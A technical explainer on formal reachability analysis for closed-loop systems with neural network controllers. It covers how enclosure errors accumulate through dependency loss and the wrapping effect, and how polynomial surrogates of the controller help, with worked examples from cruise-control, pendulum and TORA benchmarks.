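# Error accumulation in reachable-set computation for neural network controllers, and the use of surrogate models

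## The closed loop, its reachable set, and why the set is enclosed and not computed exactly

Reachability analysis is a way of proving that a system never enters a dangerous state. A program starts from all the possible initial states, computes the set of states the system can reach after each step, and checks that none of these sets contains a dangerous state. Researchers now apply the method to neural networks that steer cars, aircraft and robots. They can seldom compute the sets exactly, so they compute larger sets that contain them. The excess from each step carries into the next, and over many steps the sets can become too large to prove the system safe. Some remedies replace the network, or the camera that supplies its input, with a model that is easier to analyse.

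### A car braking behind another

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the results of a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. One of its twelve benchmarks is an adaptive cruise control. A car follows another, and the car in front suddenly brakes. Six numbers describe the situation: the position x, speed v and acceleration a of each car. For the following car they obey

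x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v²

where the last term is air drag and u is the acceleration that the controller commands. The leading car obeys the same equations with its command fixed at −2. The controller is a neural network of five layers with 20 neurons each. It reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed, and from these it computes u. It does so every 0.1 s, and u keeps its value until the next reading. One such cycle is a control step.

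Write x_k for the whole state (all six numbers) at the start of control step k, π for the network, also known as the controller or control policy, and f for the plant, the physical system on which the controller acts. Plant and controller together form the closed loop:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k))

Here f is the solution of the differential equations over 0.1 s with u held constant. Sasaki and colleagues also define discrete-time versions of their benchmarks, in which f adds to the state its current rate of change times the length of the step. These are different systems, so a proof about a discrete-time version does not apply to the original unless someone bounds the difference between them. Such a proof also does not cover what happens between control steps.

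A safety question also needs an initial set, an unsafe set and a horizon. The initial set contains every state in which the loop may start. In the benchmark, the leading car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2, the following car starts between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and both accelerations are zero. The unsafe set contains the states to avoid, here those in which the distance between the cars is less than 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the following car. The horizon is the time the proof must cover, here 5 s or 50 control steps. The initial distance is at least 79 and the required distance is at most 52.28, so the cars start well outside the unsafe set.

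The unsafe set may change with time. In another of the benchmarks, a controller has to bring an inverted pendulum's angle into the range from 0 to 1 and hold it there, but the angle may start as high as 1.175. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) treats a nearly identical pendulum as a loop of 20 steps of 0.05 s, and leaves the unsafe set empty until step 10 so that the controller has time to bring the angle into range. A specification may also include a "reach" property, which requires every trajectory to enter a goal set within the horizon. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines this with the "avoid" property and adds a bounded disturbance to each step. The "avoid" property without disturbance is enough to show how errors build up.

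### The reachable set and its enclosure

The reachable set R_k contains every state in which the closed loop can be at step k. With g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for one turn of the loop and X_0 for the initial set,

R_0 = X_0,  R_{k+1} = g(R_k) = { g(x) : x ∈ R_k }

and the loop is safe over a horizon of T steps exactly when no R_k with k ≤ T shares a state with the unsafe set of that step.

Each simulation run yields one point in R_k at each step k, so a finite number of runs leaves infinitely many points unexamined. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes that industry uses sampling widely because it scales, although it cannot give a formal guarantee. The paper names two approaches that can. One is to construct a certificate, such as a function of the state whose values prove that trajectories avoid unsafe states, but finding such a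 function is often hard. The other is reachability analysis.

Reachability tools work from the outside. In place of R_k they compute an enclosure, or overapproximation, R̂_k: a set of some simple shape that is guaranteed to contain R_k. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the plainest case. For a box B of states, their verifier finds a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of g(x) that hold for all x in B at once. These limits form a new box, which serves as the input for the next step. A method is sound if its enclosures never miss a reachable state, and for a chain of such steps soundness follows by induction:

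1. R_0 ⊆ R̂_0, because the tool starts from a set that contains the initial set.
2. If R_k ⊆ R̂_k, then R_{k+1} = g(R_k) ⊆ g(R̂_k), because applying g to more states cannot yield fewer results.
3. The tool picks R̂_{k+1} so that g(R̂_k) ⊆ R̂_{k+1}, and hence R_{k+1} ⊆ R̂_{k+1}.

The argument puts no limit on the size of R̂_k and would hold even if the tool returned the whole state space at every step. Error accumulates because the tool must cover g(R̂_k), which includes the successors of states that the real loop never visits. Part of this excess is the wrapping effect, which is growth caused by repeatedly enclosing a set in a shape that does not fit it.

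### What a verdict means

If no R̂_k intersects the unsafe set, then no R_k does either, and the system is safe. If some R̂_k does intersect it, the system may still be safe, because the states in the overlap may all belong to the surplus. The enclosure alone cannot be used to determine whether any of them is reachable. Tools therefore return one of three results: verified, falsified or unknown.

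A verdict of "falsified" needs separate evidence, namely one concrete run that ends in the unsafe set. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, begins most benchmarks with random simulations to look for such a run. If it finds one, it recomputes the run with sets, because numerical errors make an ordinary simulation unsound.

The spacecraft docking benchmark of the same competition shows how the result "unknown" can arise. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons steers a spacecraft towards another for 40 s, with one control step per second, under a speed limit that tightens as the two come closer. CORA ran for 95 seconds and returned no answer. Sasaki and colleagues report that the simulations seem stable while the reachable set "explodes over time". In the worst corner of the initial set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, a margin of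 less than 2 per cent, so even a tight enclosure can overestimate the speed only slightly before it crosses the limit. The cruise control has a much wider margin, and CORA completed its proof in about three seconds. The result "unknown" therefore depends on the tool, its settings and the margin, and is not evidence that the docking controller is dangerous.

A "verified" result holds only for the sets and equations used in the computation. CORA verified a benchmark in which a controller balances a pole on a cart, but only after its developers had shrunk the initial set to 40 per cent of its original radius in each dimension. Another entrant, immrax, supports only controllers that react continuously, so its developers analysed each benchmark without holding u constant between readings, and the resulting proof applies to a similar system, not the benchmark itself.

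### Why not compute the set exactly

The first obstacle to exact computation is theoretical and arises when the horizon is not fixed. Understanding it requires knowing what a neuron computes. A neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the result, y. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns max(y, 0). A sigmoid unit returns 1/(1 + e^(−y)), a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and tanh is a rescaled version that runs from −1 to 1. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions and its output on each region is a linear function plus a constant, whereas a sigmoid network is curved everywhere.

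In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) studied whether a loop with a given ReLU controller and plant can reach a polyhedron of target states from some state in a polyhedron of initial states, with no limit on the number of steps. They proved that this problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. This holds even if the plant just returns the controller's output as the next state.

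Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses the loop to simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal program with two counters and instructions to increase a counter, decrease it, or jump to another line if it is zero. Whether an arbitrary program of this kind ever stops is undecidable. The current line and the two counters fully describe the machine's state, and Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network that takes these three numbers and returns their values after one instruction. The trivial plant feeds the output back to the network, so the loop runs the program. The loop reaches the target "current line = stop" exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also solve the halting problem.

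The network in this construction has whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, whose width grows with the length of the program. The initial set is a single point, so running the loop computes each R_k exactly. The impossibility therefore comes from the unlimited number of steps, not from the shapes of sets or from rounding.

Schilling and Zimmermann also show that reachability is semi-decidable for ω-regular plants. A plant is ω-regular if a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite strings, can check its input-output relation when the numbers are written as binary expansions. Their procedure builds an automaton for k turns of the loop, tests whether any initial state leads into the target, and moves on to k + 1 if none does. It halts if the target is reachable and otherwise runs forever. With the unsafe set as the target, it will eventually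 find a violation if one exists, but it can never report that a system is safe. The ω-regular class includes multi-mode linear maps, which switch between finitely many linear update rules. Some cruise-control models take this form, but the competition's does not, because its drag grows as the square of the speed.

A fixed horizon removes this obstacle. The image of a polyhedron under a ReLU network is a finite union of polyhedra, so if the plant preserves such unions, as an affine plant does, a program can compute R_1 through R_T exactly and check each one. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation. Each ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative on a polyhedron may split it in two. The pendulum controller in *Polyhedral Enclosures* has two hidden layers of 25 units, which allows at most 2^50 (about 10^15) on-off patterns in one control step and 2^1000 over 20 steps. Most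 of these patterns never occur, but the number of polyhedra can still grow by a large factor at each step.

An efficient general method for computing the set exactly is unlikely to exist. As Schilling and Zimmermann recall, Guy Katz and colleagues showed that reachability is NP-complete even for a single pass through a ReLU network, and every known algorithm for such a problem needs exponential time in the worst case. In *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016), Bazille, Bournez and colleagues studied repeated application of continuous piecewise affine maps. They proved that deciding whether one region can reach another within T steps is NP-complete in two or more dimensions, and that the question is undecidable without the bound on T. They do not treat neural networks, but a ReLU controller with an affine plant forms a continuous piecewise affine map, so their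 result is a fair indication of the difficulty.

Curvature is another obstacle to computing the set exactly. The pendulum's equation contains a sine, the cruise control's contains a square, and many controllers use sigmoid or tanh units. These functions map a polyhedron to a set with curved sides, which no finite union of polyhedra describes exactly. For most practical loops, an enclosure is therefore the only finite description that a tool can store and pass on.

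Four shapes recur in the literature:

- A box gives each coordinate a lower and an upper limit.
- A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, its generators, each multiplied by a coefficient that may take any value between −1 and 1.
- A star set also adds multiples of fixed vectors to a centre, but it restricts the coefficients by linear inequalities of any kind.
- A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that bounds everything the polynomial misses.

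Boxes are the cheapest and keep the least information. The other three record, to differing degrees, how one coordinate depends on another.

### Three places for a surrogate

The shape of the set is one thing that a tool can choose. Another is the system to which it applies g. A surrogate is a simpler model that takes the place of a part of the loop during the analysis, and it preserves soundness if the tool accounts for the difference. Let s be a surrogate for the controller, and suppose someone has proved that |π(x) − s(x)| ≤ ε for every x in R̂_k. Then

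g(R̂_k) ⊆ { f(x, s(x) + e) : x ∈ R̂_k, |e| ≤ ε }

and a tool that encloses the set on the right has also enclosed the one on the left. The induction goes through as before. The bound ε is the surrogate gap, and letting e range over it is inflation, which adds surplus at every step in exchange for a controller that is easier to handle. The bound has to hold on all of R̂_k, including the states that the real loop never visits.

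The most local surrogate is a polynomial that the tool refits to the network at each control step. It needs to match π only on the current R̂_k, so a low-degree polynomial may be accurate enough while the set is small. As the set grows, the fit worsens, and the larger approximation error makes the next set larger still. Tools that represent the plant with polynomials can combine the surrogate directly with the plant model. Examples in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) include ReachNN, which uses Bernstein polynomials, and POLAR, which uses Taylor models.

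A second option is to train a smaller network once, before the analysis starts, and prove a single bound ε on the gap between its output and the original network's over a whole region of states. The tool then analyses the small network at every step. The proof may take a lot of computation, but it is done only once. However, ε has to cover the largest gap in the region, even when the system is in a part where the gap is smaller, and the guarantee no longer holds once an enclosure leaves the region.

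The third place is in front of the controller. If the network steers by camera, its input is an image, and nobody has an equation for how the state of the world produces that image. Some researchers fill this gap with a generator, a neural network that produces an image from the state and a few extra numbers representing variation in light, background and the like. The generator and controller together form one large network from state to action, which reachability tools can process like any other controller. The resulting proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges. Whether these include the real camera's images has to be checked by measurement, because there is no formula for the camera against which to prove an ε.

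## How error enters one step and grows over many

At each control step, a reachability tool bounds the network's output, bounds the plant's response, and stores the result as a set of some simple shape. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) divides the resulting excess over the true reachable set into propagation error, which comes from simplifying the functions that the set passes through, and shape mismatch error, which comes from storing the result in a shape that does not fit it. The effect of either error over a long horizon depends on how fast it grows with the set and how strongly the control loop magnifies the excess from earlier steps.

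### Simplifying the network, the plant or both

CROWN, a widely used algorithm for bounding neural networks, encloses each unit's activation function between two lines and combines these into linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output. If a ReLU's input ranges from −r to r, the tightest line above it rises from 0 at −r to r at r, so at an input of 0 the line gives r/2 while the ReLU gives 0. If the input range lies entirely on one side of 0, the ReLU is linear there and the line matches it exactly. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, note that the bounds tighten as the box of input states shrinks, and prove that they equal the network's output when the box is a single state.

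Many tools also replace the plant's equations with linear ones plus an error interval. If the pendulum's angle lies within r radians of some middle value, the tangent to the sine at that value differs from the sine by at most r²/2. Halving the range of angles therefore divides this bound by four, whereas it only halves the error of the ReLU.

A surrogate adds its gap ε to these errors. A gap proved once in advance does not shrink with the set, whereas the gap of a polynomial refitted at every step depends on the current set.

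### Dependency loss

The one-dimensional loop x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k with the controller u_k = −0.5x_k simplifies to x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k, so the true reachable set halves in width at each step. If the state starts anywhere between −1 and 1, after ten steps the set extends about 0.001 to either side of zero.

Now suppose a tool bounds the control action first. It finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this interval to the one for x, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. The upper end requires x = 1 and u = 0.5 together. That never happens, because this controller always pushes x towards zero, but the two separate intervals don't record how u depends on x. The half-width grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step and is about 58 after ten steps, although the real loop is stable.

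This is dependency loss. Rump and Kashiwagi give a short example in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*. In interval arithmetic, X − X is zero only when X is a single number. If X runs from −1 to 1, the result runs from −2 to 2. Affine arithmetic avoids this by describing linked quantities with shared coefficients, as a zonotope does. In the loop above, x = ζ and u = −0.5ζ share the coefficient ζ, so their sum is exactly 0.5ζ.

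Affine arithmetic sometimes gives looser bounds than ordinary interval arithmetic. Rump and Kashiwagi give the example of squaring 2 + ζ, which lies between 1 and 3. The standard affine rule for products returns a range from −1 to 9, while interval arithmetic returns the correct range from 1 to 9. Their software therefore stores both the affine form and the interval.

The same loss occurs in larger systems. Entesari and Fazlyab study plants of the form x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bπ(x_k) + e, where A and B are matrices and e is a constant vector. Enclosing the plant and control terms separately and then adding the two sets pairs every state with every control action, which enlarges the result unnecessarily. Entesari and Fazlyab instead rewrite the whole loop as a single ReLU network and bound its output.

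Dependency loss can also happen when one tool hands a set to another. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, describe tools that use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and therefore have to convert between the two in every control cycle. In one of their examples, the first coordinate of a set is

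0.6a² − 0.5a + 0.4b + 1.7

with a and b between −1 and 1. The zonotope keeps the linear terms exactly and encloses the squared term in an interval from 0 to 0.6, as if a² could vary independently of a. The true coordinate runs from about 1.2 to 3.2, while the zonotope's runs from 0.8 to 3.2 and is about 20 per cent wider. One such conversion may be harmless, but the loop repeats it at every control step.

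### Shape mismatch and the wrapping effect

A tool can lose accuracy even when its model of the loop is exact. Suppose the initial set is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and each step of the loop rotates every state by 45° about the square's centre. After one step, the smallest box that contains the rotated square and has sides parallel to the axes is √2 times as wide as the original. If the tool rotates this box and encloses it again, the width grows by another factor of √2. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

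Smaller steps make this worse because the tool encloses the set in a new box more often. For a rotation by an angle α of at most 90°, the box grows by a factor of cos α + sin α at each step. A full turn in 36 steps of 10° enlarges it by a factor of about 200, and as the steps shrink, the total growth approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535.

Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, gives the factor q by which boxes eventually grow at each step under a linear map with matrix A. It is the largest eigenvalue, in magnitude, of the matrix formed by replacing every entry of A with its absolute value. This factor can be far larger than the growth of the true set. In one of his examples, the map stretches one direction by 2 and shrinks another by half, yet q is 10. A true uncertainty of 10^(−15) in the stretched direction would take about 50 steps to reach 1, but the box reaches that size in about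 15.

This kind of growth also magnifies rounding errors, so the error can become large even when the initial state is known exactly. If errors grow by a factor of √2 per step, a rounding error of 10^(−16) exceeds 0.01 in fewer than 100 steps.

Error accumulation has been a problem since the first attempts to compute guaranteed bounds for differential equations. Ramon Moore used Taylor expansions with error intervals in his 1962 thesis on interval analysis. He published a book in 1966, and *A more complete interval arithmetic* (Kahan, 1968) extended its arithmetic to further kinds of interval. Neumaier's paper on the wrapping effect appeared in *Validation Numerics* (1993). Entesari and Fazlyab cite it for the accumulation of error in neural control loops, as do Schilling and colleagues. Both of these later papers use "wrapping effect" for the accumulation as a whole. In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier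 uses the term for the overestimation that arises in long chains of nested operations, and he treats this as a special form of dependency loss. Wrapping and dependency loss overlap because a box around a tilted square also discards the link between the square's two coordinates.

### How errors add up

A short calculation bounds the total excess after many steps. Let e_k be the greatest distance from any state in the enclosure R̂_k to the nearest state in the true set R_k. As before, let g be one turn of the loop, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two states. Let δ be the most that the tool adds in one step, so that every state in R̂_{k+1} lies within δ of g(R̂_k).

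1. Take any state z in R̂_{k+1}. It lies within δ of g(y) for some state y in R̂_k.
2. The state y lies within e_k of some state x in R_k.
3. One turn of the loop stretches distances by at most L, so g(y) lies within L·e_k of g(x), which belongs to R_{k+1}.

Therefore e_{k+1} ≤ L·e_k + δ. If the tool starts from the exact initial set, then e_0 = 0, and applying the inequality k times gives

e_k ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = δ(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

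for L other than 1. If L = 1, the bound is kδ. With δ = 0.01, small differences in L have large effects:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.093 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, the loop shrinks old errors at every step, and the total never exceeds δ/(1 − L), here 0.1. When L is above 1, the oldest errors dominate the total. Greater precision within each step then helps little. For example, with L = 1.1, making δ ten times smaller extends the horizon by only about 24 steps.

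The bound is pessimistic for loops that stretch distances only in some places or directions, because L is the largest stretch factor anywhere in the region. A cautious estimate of L can also make the bound much larger. If the true constant is 0.9 but the smallest provable value is 1.1, the error bound at step 50 rises from less than 0.1 to 11.6.

### Why an enclosure can blow up suddenly

Most sources of excess depend on the width of the set, so a constant δ makes the growth look steadier than it is. Some grow in proportion to the width, which raises the growth factor. In the one-dimensional loop above, treating the control as independent adds the full width again and raises the factor from its true value of 0.5 to 1.5. Enclosing the rotated square in a box adds 41 per cent of its width.

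Other sources of error grow with the square of the set's width. Neumaier compares several ways of bounding the function 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) for x between −r and r. Plain interval arithmetic overestimates the range by about two thirds at both r = 0.1 and r = 0.01. A centred form, which bounds the function's slope around a middle point, overestimates it by about 15 per cent at r = 0.1 but only 1.5 per cent at r = 0.01, because its excess is proportional to r². Neumaier warns that this holds only for sufficiently narrow sets, and that on wide ones a centred form may be worse than plain interval arithmetic.

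A simple model of the width w_k of an enclosure therefore has two terms:

w_{k+1} = L·w_k + c·w_k²

Here L is the growth factor of the enclosure, including any excess proportional to the width, and c measures the quadratic excess. The enclosure shrinks when L + c·w_k < 1, or equivalently when w_k < (1 − L)/c. Above this threshold it grows, and the larger width increases the factor L + c·w_k at the next step.

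With L = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2. An enclosure that starts with a width of 0.19 shrinks to 0.15 after 20 steps and 0.10 after 30. With the same loop and tool, an enclosure that starts at 0.21 grows to 0.29 after 20 steps, 0.77 after 30, 14 after 35, and more than 6,000 after 37.

Neumaier reports a real computation with a similarly abrupt end. Rudolf Lohner ran his differential equation solver AWA, which uses slanted boxes to limit wrapping, on a two-dimensional system, starting from a single point close to an unstable fixed point. At time 30.7, after roughly one period of the motion, AWA still bounded both coordinates to within 0.01. At time 33.9 it broke down, with bounds of −196 and 196 on the first coordinate. A conserved quantity keeps the true coordinate between about −2.1 and 2.1.

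Instability helped cause this collapse. Shortly before the accuracy failed, the enclosure had grown to include the fixed point. States on opposite sides of such a point can move away in opposite directions, and the enclosure has to cover all of them. From an initial state further away, the same solver lasted until time 322. On a stable linear system, its interval grew no wider than about 4 × 10^(−14) until time 1,000.

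Because of the threshold, shrinking the initial set can reduce the final error more than proportionally. Neumaier cites Eijgenraam's proof that an algorithm similar to Lohner's can enclose the trajectories over any chosen time span if the initial set is small enough and the arithmetic is exact. A threshold could also explain why CORA completed the cart-pole benchmark only after its developers shrank the initial set.

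### Charging a surrogate gap at every step or once

Let s again be a surrogate for the controller π with gap ε, and suppose that any change in the control action changes the next state by at most M times as much. A proof about the surrogate can account for the gap in two ways.

One method, inflation, treats the gap as a disturbance to the control at every step and increases δ by up to M·ε. It includes behaviour that the original network cannot produce, because the real difference π(x) − s(x) is a fixed function of the state, while the tool allows it to be ε at one step and −ε at the next even if the state is the same.

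The alternative is to analyse the surrogate's loop without any disturbance and to bound separately how far its trajectories can drift from the original's. Let x_k be a trajectory of the original loop and y_k the surrogate's trajectory from the same initial state, and let d_k be the distance between them. Comparing both with f(y_k, π(y_k)), the state that the original controller would produce from y_k, gives

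d_{k+1} ≤ |f(x_k, π(x_k)) − f(y_k, π(y_k))| + |f(y_k, π(y_k)) − f(y_k, s(y_k))| ≤ L·d_k + M·ε

Since d_0 = 0, we have d_k ≤ M·ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1). The tool enlarges the surrogate's enclosure by this bound before comparing it with the unsafe states, but starts the next step from the unenlarged enclosure.

Both methods lead to the same geometric sum, so charging the gap once does not remove the accumulation. It does keep the gap from widening the sets on which the tool computes. To see what this can be worth, take L = 0.9 both for the loop and for the enclosure, c = 0.5 as before, and M·ε = 0.002. A disturbance at every step pushes out both ends of the set and adds 0.004 to the width:

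w_{k+1} = 0.9w_k + 0.5w_k² + 0.004

Adding the gap at every step lowers the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.145, so an enclosure that starts at a width of 0.16 diverges. If the width added per step exceeded 0.005, there would be no threshold and every enclosure would diverge. If the gap is instead added once, at the end, the surrogate's enclosure shrinks from 0.16 towards zero. The surrogate's trajectories stay within 0.02 of the original system's, so the gap adds at most 0.04 to the final width.

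This advantage depends on how small an L can be proved. The inequality above needs the Lipschitz constant of the original loop, including the large network that the surrogate was meant to replace. Comparing both trajectories with f(x_k, s(x_k)) would allow the surrogate's constant to be used, but ε would then have to hold at the states that the original loop visits. If the best provable L is 1.1, the drift after 50 steps could be as large as 2.3. Treating the error as a disturbance at every step requires no such constant, and the tool can use the loop's actual behaviour on the current set. For systems that steer by camera, the two ways of accounting for error correspond to a one-step and a multi-step error, which researchers have to measure.

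### When a stabilising controller limits the growth

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a version of the error recurrence for boxes in continuous time. Their tool computes the box by solving one differential equation, the embedding system, for its lowest and highest corners. Let r(t) be the greatest difference in any coordinate between these corners and a given trajectory of the loop. The theorem states that

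r(t) ≤ e^(ct)·r(0) + (ℓ_u·η + ℓ_w·ω)(e^(ct) − 1)/c

where

- c, the contraction rate, limits how fast two solutions of the embedding system move apart, or, if it is negative, guarantees how fast they converge;
- η is the greatest difference between the network's output at a state and the computed bounds at that state;
- ω is the greatest difference between the actual disturbance and its limits;
- ℓ_u and ℓ_w measure how strongly the control and the disturbance affect the motion of the corners.

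The factor e^(ct) corresponds to L^k in the discrete version, and ℓ_u·η is an error attributed to the control throughout the run. A surrogate gap treated as a disturbance would enter in the same place. The quantity r(t) includes the true width of the reachable set as well as the excess. Harapanahalli and colleagues use the theorem to decide where and when to split a set. To simplify the proof, they assume that the network updates its output continuously, so the theorem does not directly cover control actions held constant between readings.

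If c is negative, the effect of the initial width dies away and the remaining error never exceeds (ℓ_u·η + ℓ_w·ω)/|c|, however long the horizon. A stable loop does not guarantee a negative c, because c is the rate of the embedding system. For a linear system, c is the largest row sum of the embedding system's matrix after each off-diagonal entry is replaced by its absolute value. The steady rotation x′ = y, y′ = −x gives c = 1, so over a full turn, which takes time 2π, the box may grow by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. The rotating square approaches the same factor as its steps become smaller. Adding friction at a rate b to both equations changes c to 1 − b. The true trajectories converge for any positive b, but the theorem guarantees a shrinking box only if b is greater than 1.

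The tool also has to preserve the link between state and control. A trajectory can leave a box only through a face, where one coordinate has a known value, and the embedding system evaluates the network's bounds with that coordinate fixed. For the continuous loop x′ = u with u = −0.5x, this gives the correct rate, c = −0.5.

Computing c is usually complicated for a neural network, so Harapanahalli and colleagues also give a simpler upper limit. It is the rate of the plant's embedding system without the controller, plus ℓ_u times a Lipschitz constant of the network's bounds. In the example, this limit is 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which has the wrong sign. A Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the controller reacts but not in which direction, so the limit can be negative only if the plant contracts without the controller.

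## Replacing the controller by a polynomial at every step

A tool that passes only a range of control actions to the plant solver suffers from dependency loss. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) demonstrates this on TORA, an oscillator that a motor steadies by turning a mass. The system has four state variables, and a network with 300 neurons sets the motor's command once per second. When the solver received only the range, the enclosure grew too large to continue after two control steps, even though the initial box was only 0.01 wide in each coordinate. With a polynomial approximation of the network in place of the range, the analysis ran for all 20 steps.

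The polynomial is a surrogate that the tool refits at every control step. Tools of this kind usually store the state set as a Taylor model, whose interval part is known as the remainder. Each control step then has four parts:

1. Take the Taylor model that encloses the states at the start of the step.
2. Find a polynomial p and a bound ε such that |π(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε for every state x in the enclosure.
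3. Substitute the Taylor model into p and add the interval [−ε, ε]. This describes the control action as a polynomial in the initial state plus a remainder.
4. Solve the plant's equations for one control step with this action. The solution gives the Taylor model for the next step.

Replacing the controller by a polynomial preserves the link between state and action. For example, assume that the controller in the earlier loop x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k always stays within 0.01 of −0.5x. If x = ζ, with ζ between −1 and 1, then u = −0.5ζ + e with |e| ≤ 0.01. The next state is x + u = 0.5ζ + e, which is at most 0.51 from zero. A tool that used only the range of u would get a bound of more than 1.5.

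The remainder is still subject to dependency loss. At the second step the state is 0.5ζ + e, so the control action contains the term −0.5e. Standard Taylor-model arithmetic stores this term as a separate interval, without its dependence on e, so the two intervals add up where they should partly cancel. The half-width r of the remainder then follows r_{k+1} = 1.5r_k + 0.01. After ten steps r is 1.13, while the polynomial part has shrunk to 0.001. If the tool also kept track of e, r would never exceed 0.02. A polynomial surrogate therefore delays the growth caused by dependency loss, for a time that depends on the size of ε and on how the tool handles remainders.

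### The same fit on a set twice as wide

A Bernstein polynomial of degree k uses the function's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points and blends them with weights that vary with x. For a ReLU on the interval from −r to r, the degree-2 version uses the values 0, 0 and r, which give

(x + r)²/(4r)

This curve never lies below the ReLU, and the gap is largest at x = 0, where it is r/4. Lowering the curve by r/8 leaves an error of at most r/8 in either direction, so doubling the width of the interval doubles the error. On [−1, 1] the surrogate is (x + 1)²/4 − 0.125 with ε = 0.125, and on [−2, 2] it is (x + 2)²/8 − 0.25 with ε = 0.25. Raising the degree reduces the error slowly, because polynomials are smooth and the ReLU has a corner. At degree 100, ε on [−1, 1] is still 0.02.

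For a smooth function such as tanh, a natural choice is the Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its first derivatives at the centre of the set. Around 0, the cubic version is x − x³/3. Its error is largest at the ends of the interval:

| Surrogate | ε on [−1, 1] | ε on [−2, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Bernstein, degree 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| tanh, Taylor, degree 3 | 0.095 | 1.63 |
| tanh, Taylor, degree 5 | 0.038 | 2.64 |
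| tanh, Taylor, degree 7 | 0.016 | 4.27 |

Doubling the width multiplies the cubic's error by 17. On the wider set, all three Taylor surrogates have larger errors than the constant 0, which needs only ε = 0.97 because tanh stays between −0.97 and 0.97 there. Adding terms improves the fit on the narrow set but worsens it on the wide one.

### Fitting the whole network at once

Dutta and colleagues find p by regression. They draw sample states from the enclosure, run the network on each, and choose the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, with a penalty on large coefficients. In all their tests p has degree 2. They call the pair of p and its error interval a polynomial rule.

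Regression fits p only to the samples, so the bound ε needs a separate proof that covers every state in the enclosure. Computing the largest difference between a ReLU network and a quadratic polynomial is a mixed-integer nonlinear problem, and the solvers of the time could not handle it even for tiny networks. Dutta and colleagues therefore go through an intermediate function f:

1. They divide the enclosure into boxes on which a linear approximation of p stays within a chosen tolerance. Together the linear pieces form f.
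2. They compute the largest and smallest values of π − f. Both functions are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program can describe the problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU and each piece of f. Their earlier tool Sherlock solves such programs and uses the network's gradients to speed up the search.
3. They add the tolerance from the first step to the result.

For a TORA box 0.1 wide in each coordinate, the fitted polynomial was

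0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001, and ε was 0.018. Over this box the linear terms alone move the control action by about 0.22 in either direction. A bare range would therefore have to be more than ten times as wide as the remainder, and nearly all of the variation in u stays linked to the state. The fit did not remain this good. The largest ε during the 20-step run was 0.068, almost four times the value for the initial box.

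Directly combining Sherlock's ranges with the same plant solver succeeded on none of the benchmarks, while the polynomial rules succeeded on all of them. Dutta and colleagues say their method may still fail when the initial set is large, which leaves a large ε or requires a high-degree polynomial, or when trajectories spread apart before converging, which can make the overestimation grow very large. Their remedy in the second case is to split the state space, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

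Their implementation handles only ReLU networks. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) removed this restriction. Its method needs only a Lipschitz constant L of the network, so it also covers sigmoid and tanh networks and networks that mix activation functions. It encloses the current states in a box, runs the network on a regular grid in that box, and uses the outputs to build a Bernstein polynomial in all the network's inputs.

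The method needs far more computation for networks with many inputs, because a polynomial of degree d in each of m inputs requires a grid of (d + 1)^m points. With degree 3, the network must be evaluated 16 times for two inputs, 4,096 times for six and about 17 million times for twelve.

ReachNN offers two ways of finding ε. A classical theorem about Bernstein polynomials gives a bound before any sampling:

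ε = (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/d_m) · (longest side of the box)

This error bound is often far larger than the actual error. For tanh on [−1, 1], where L = 1, the bound at degree 3 is 0.58, but the Bernstein polynomial's error is 0.06.

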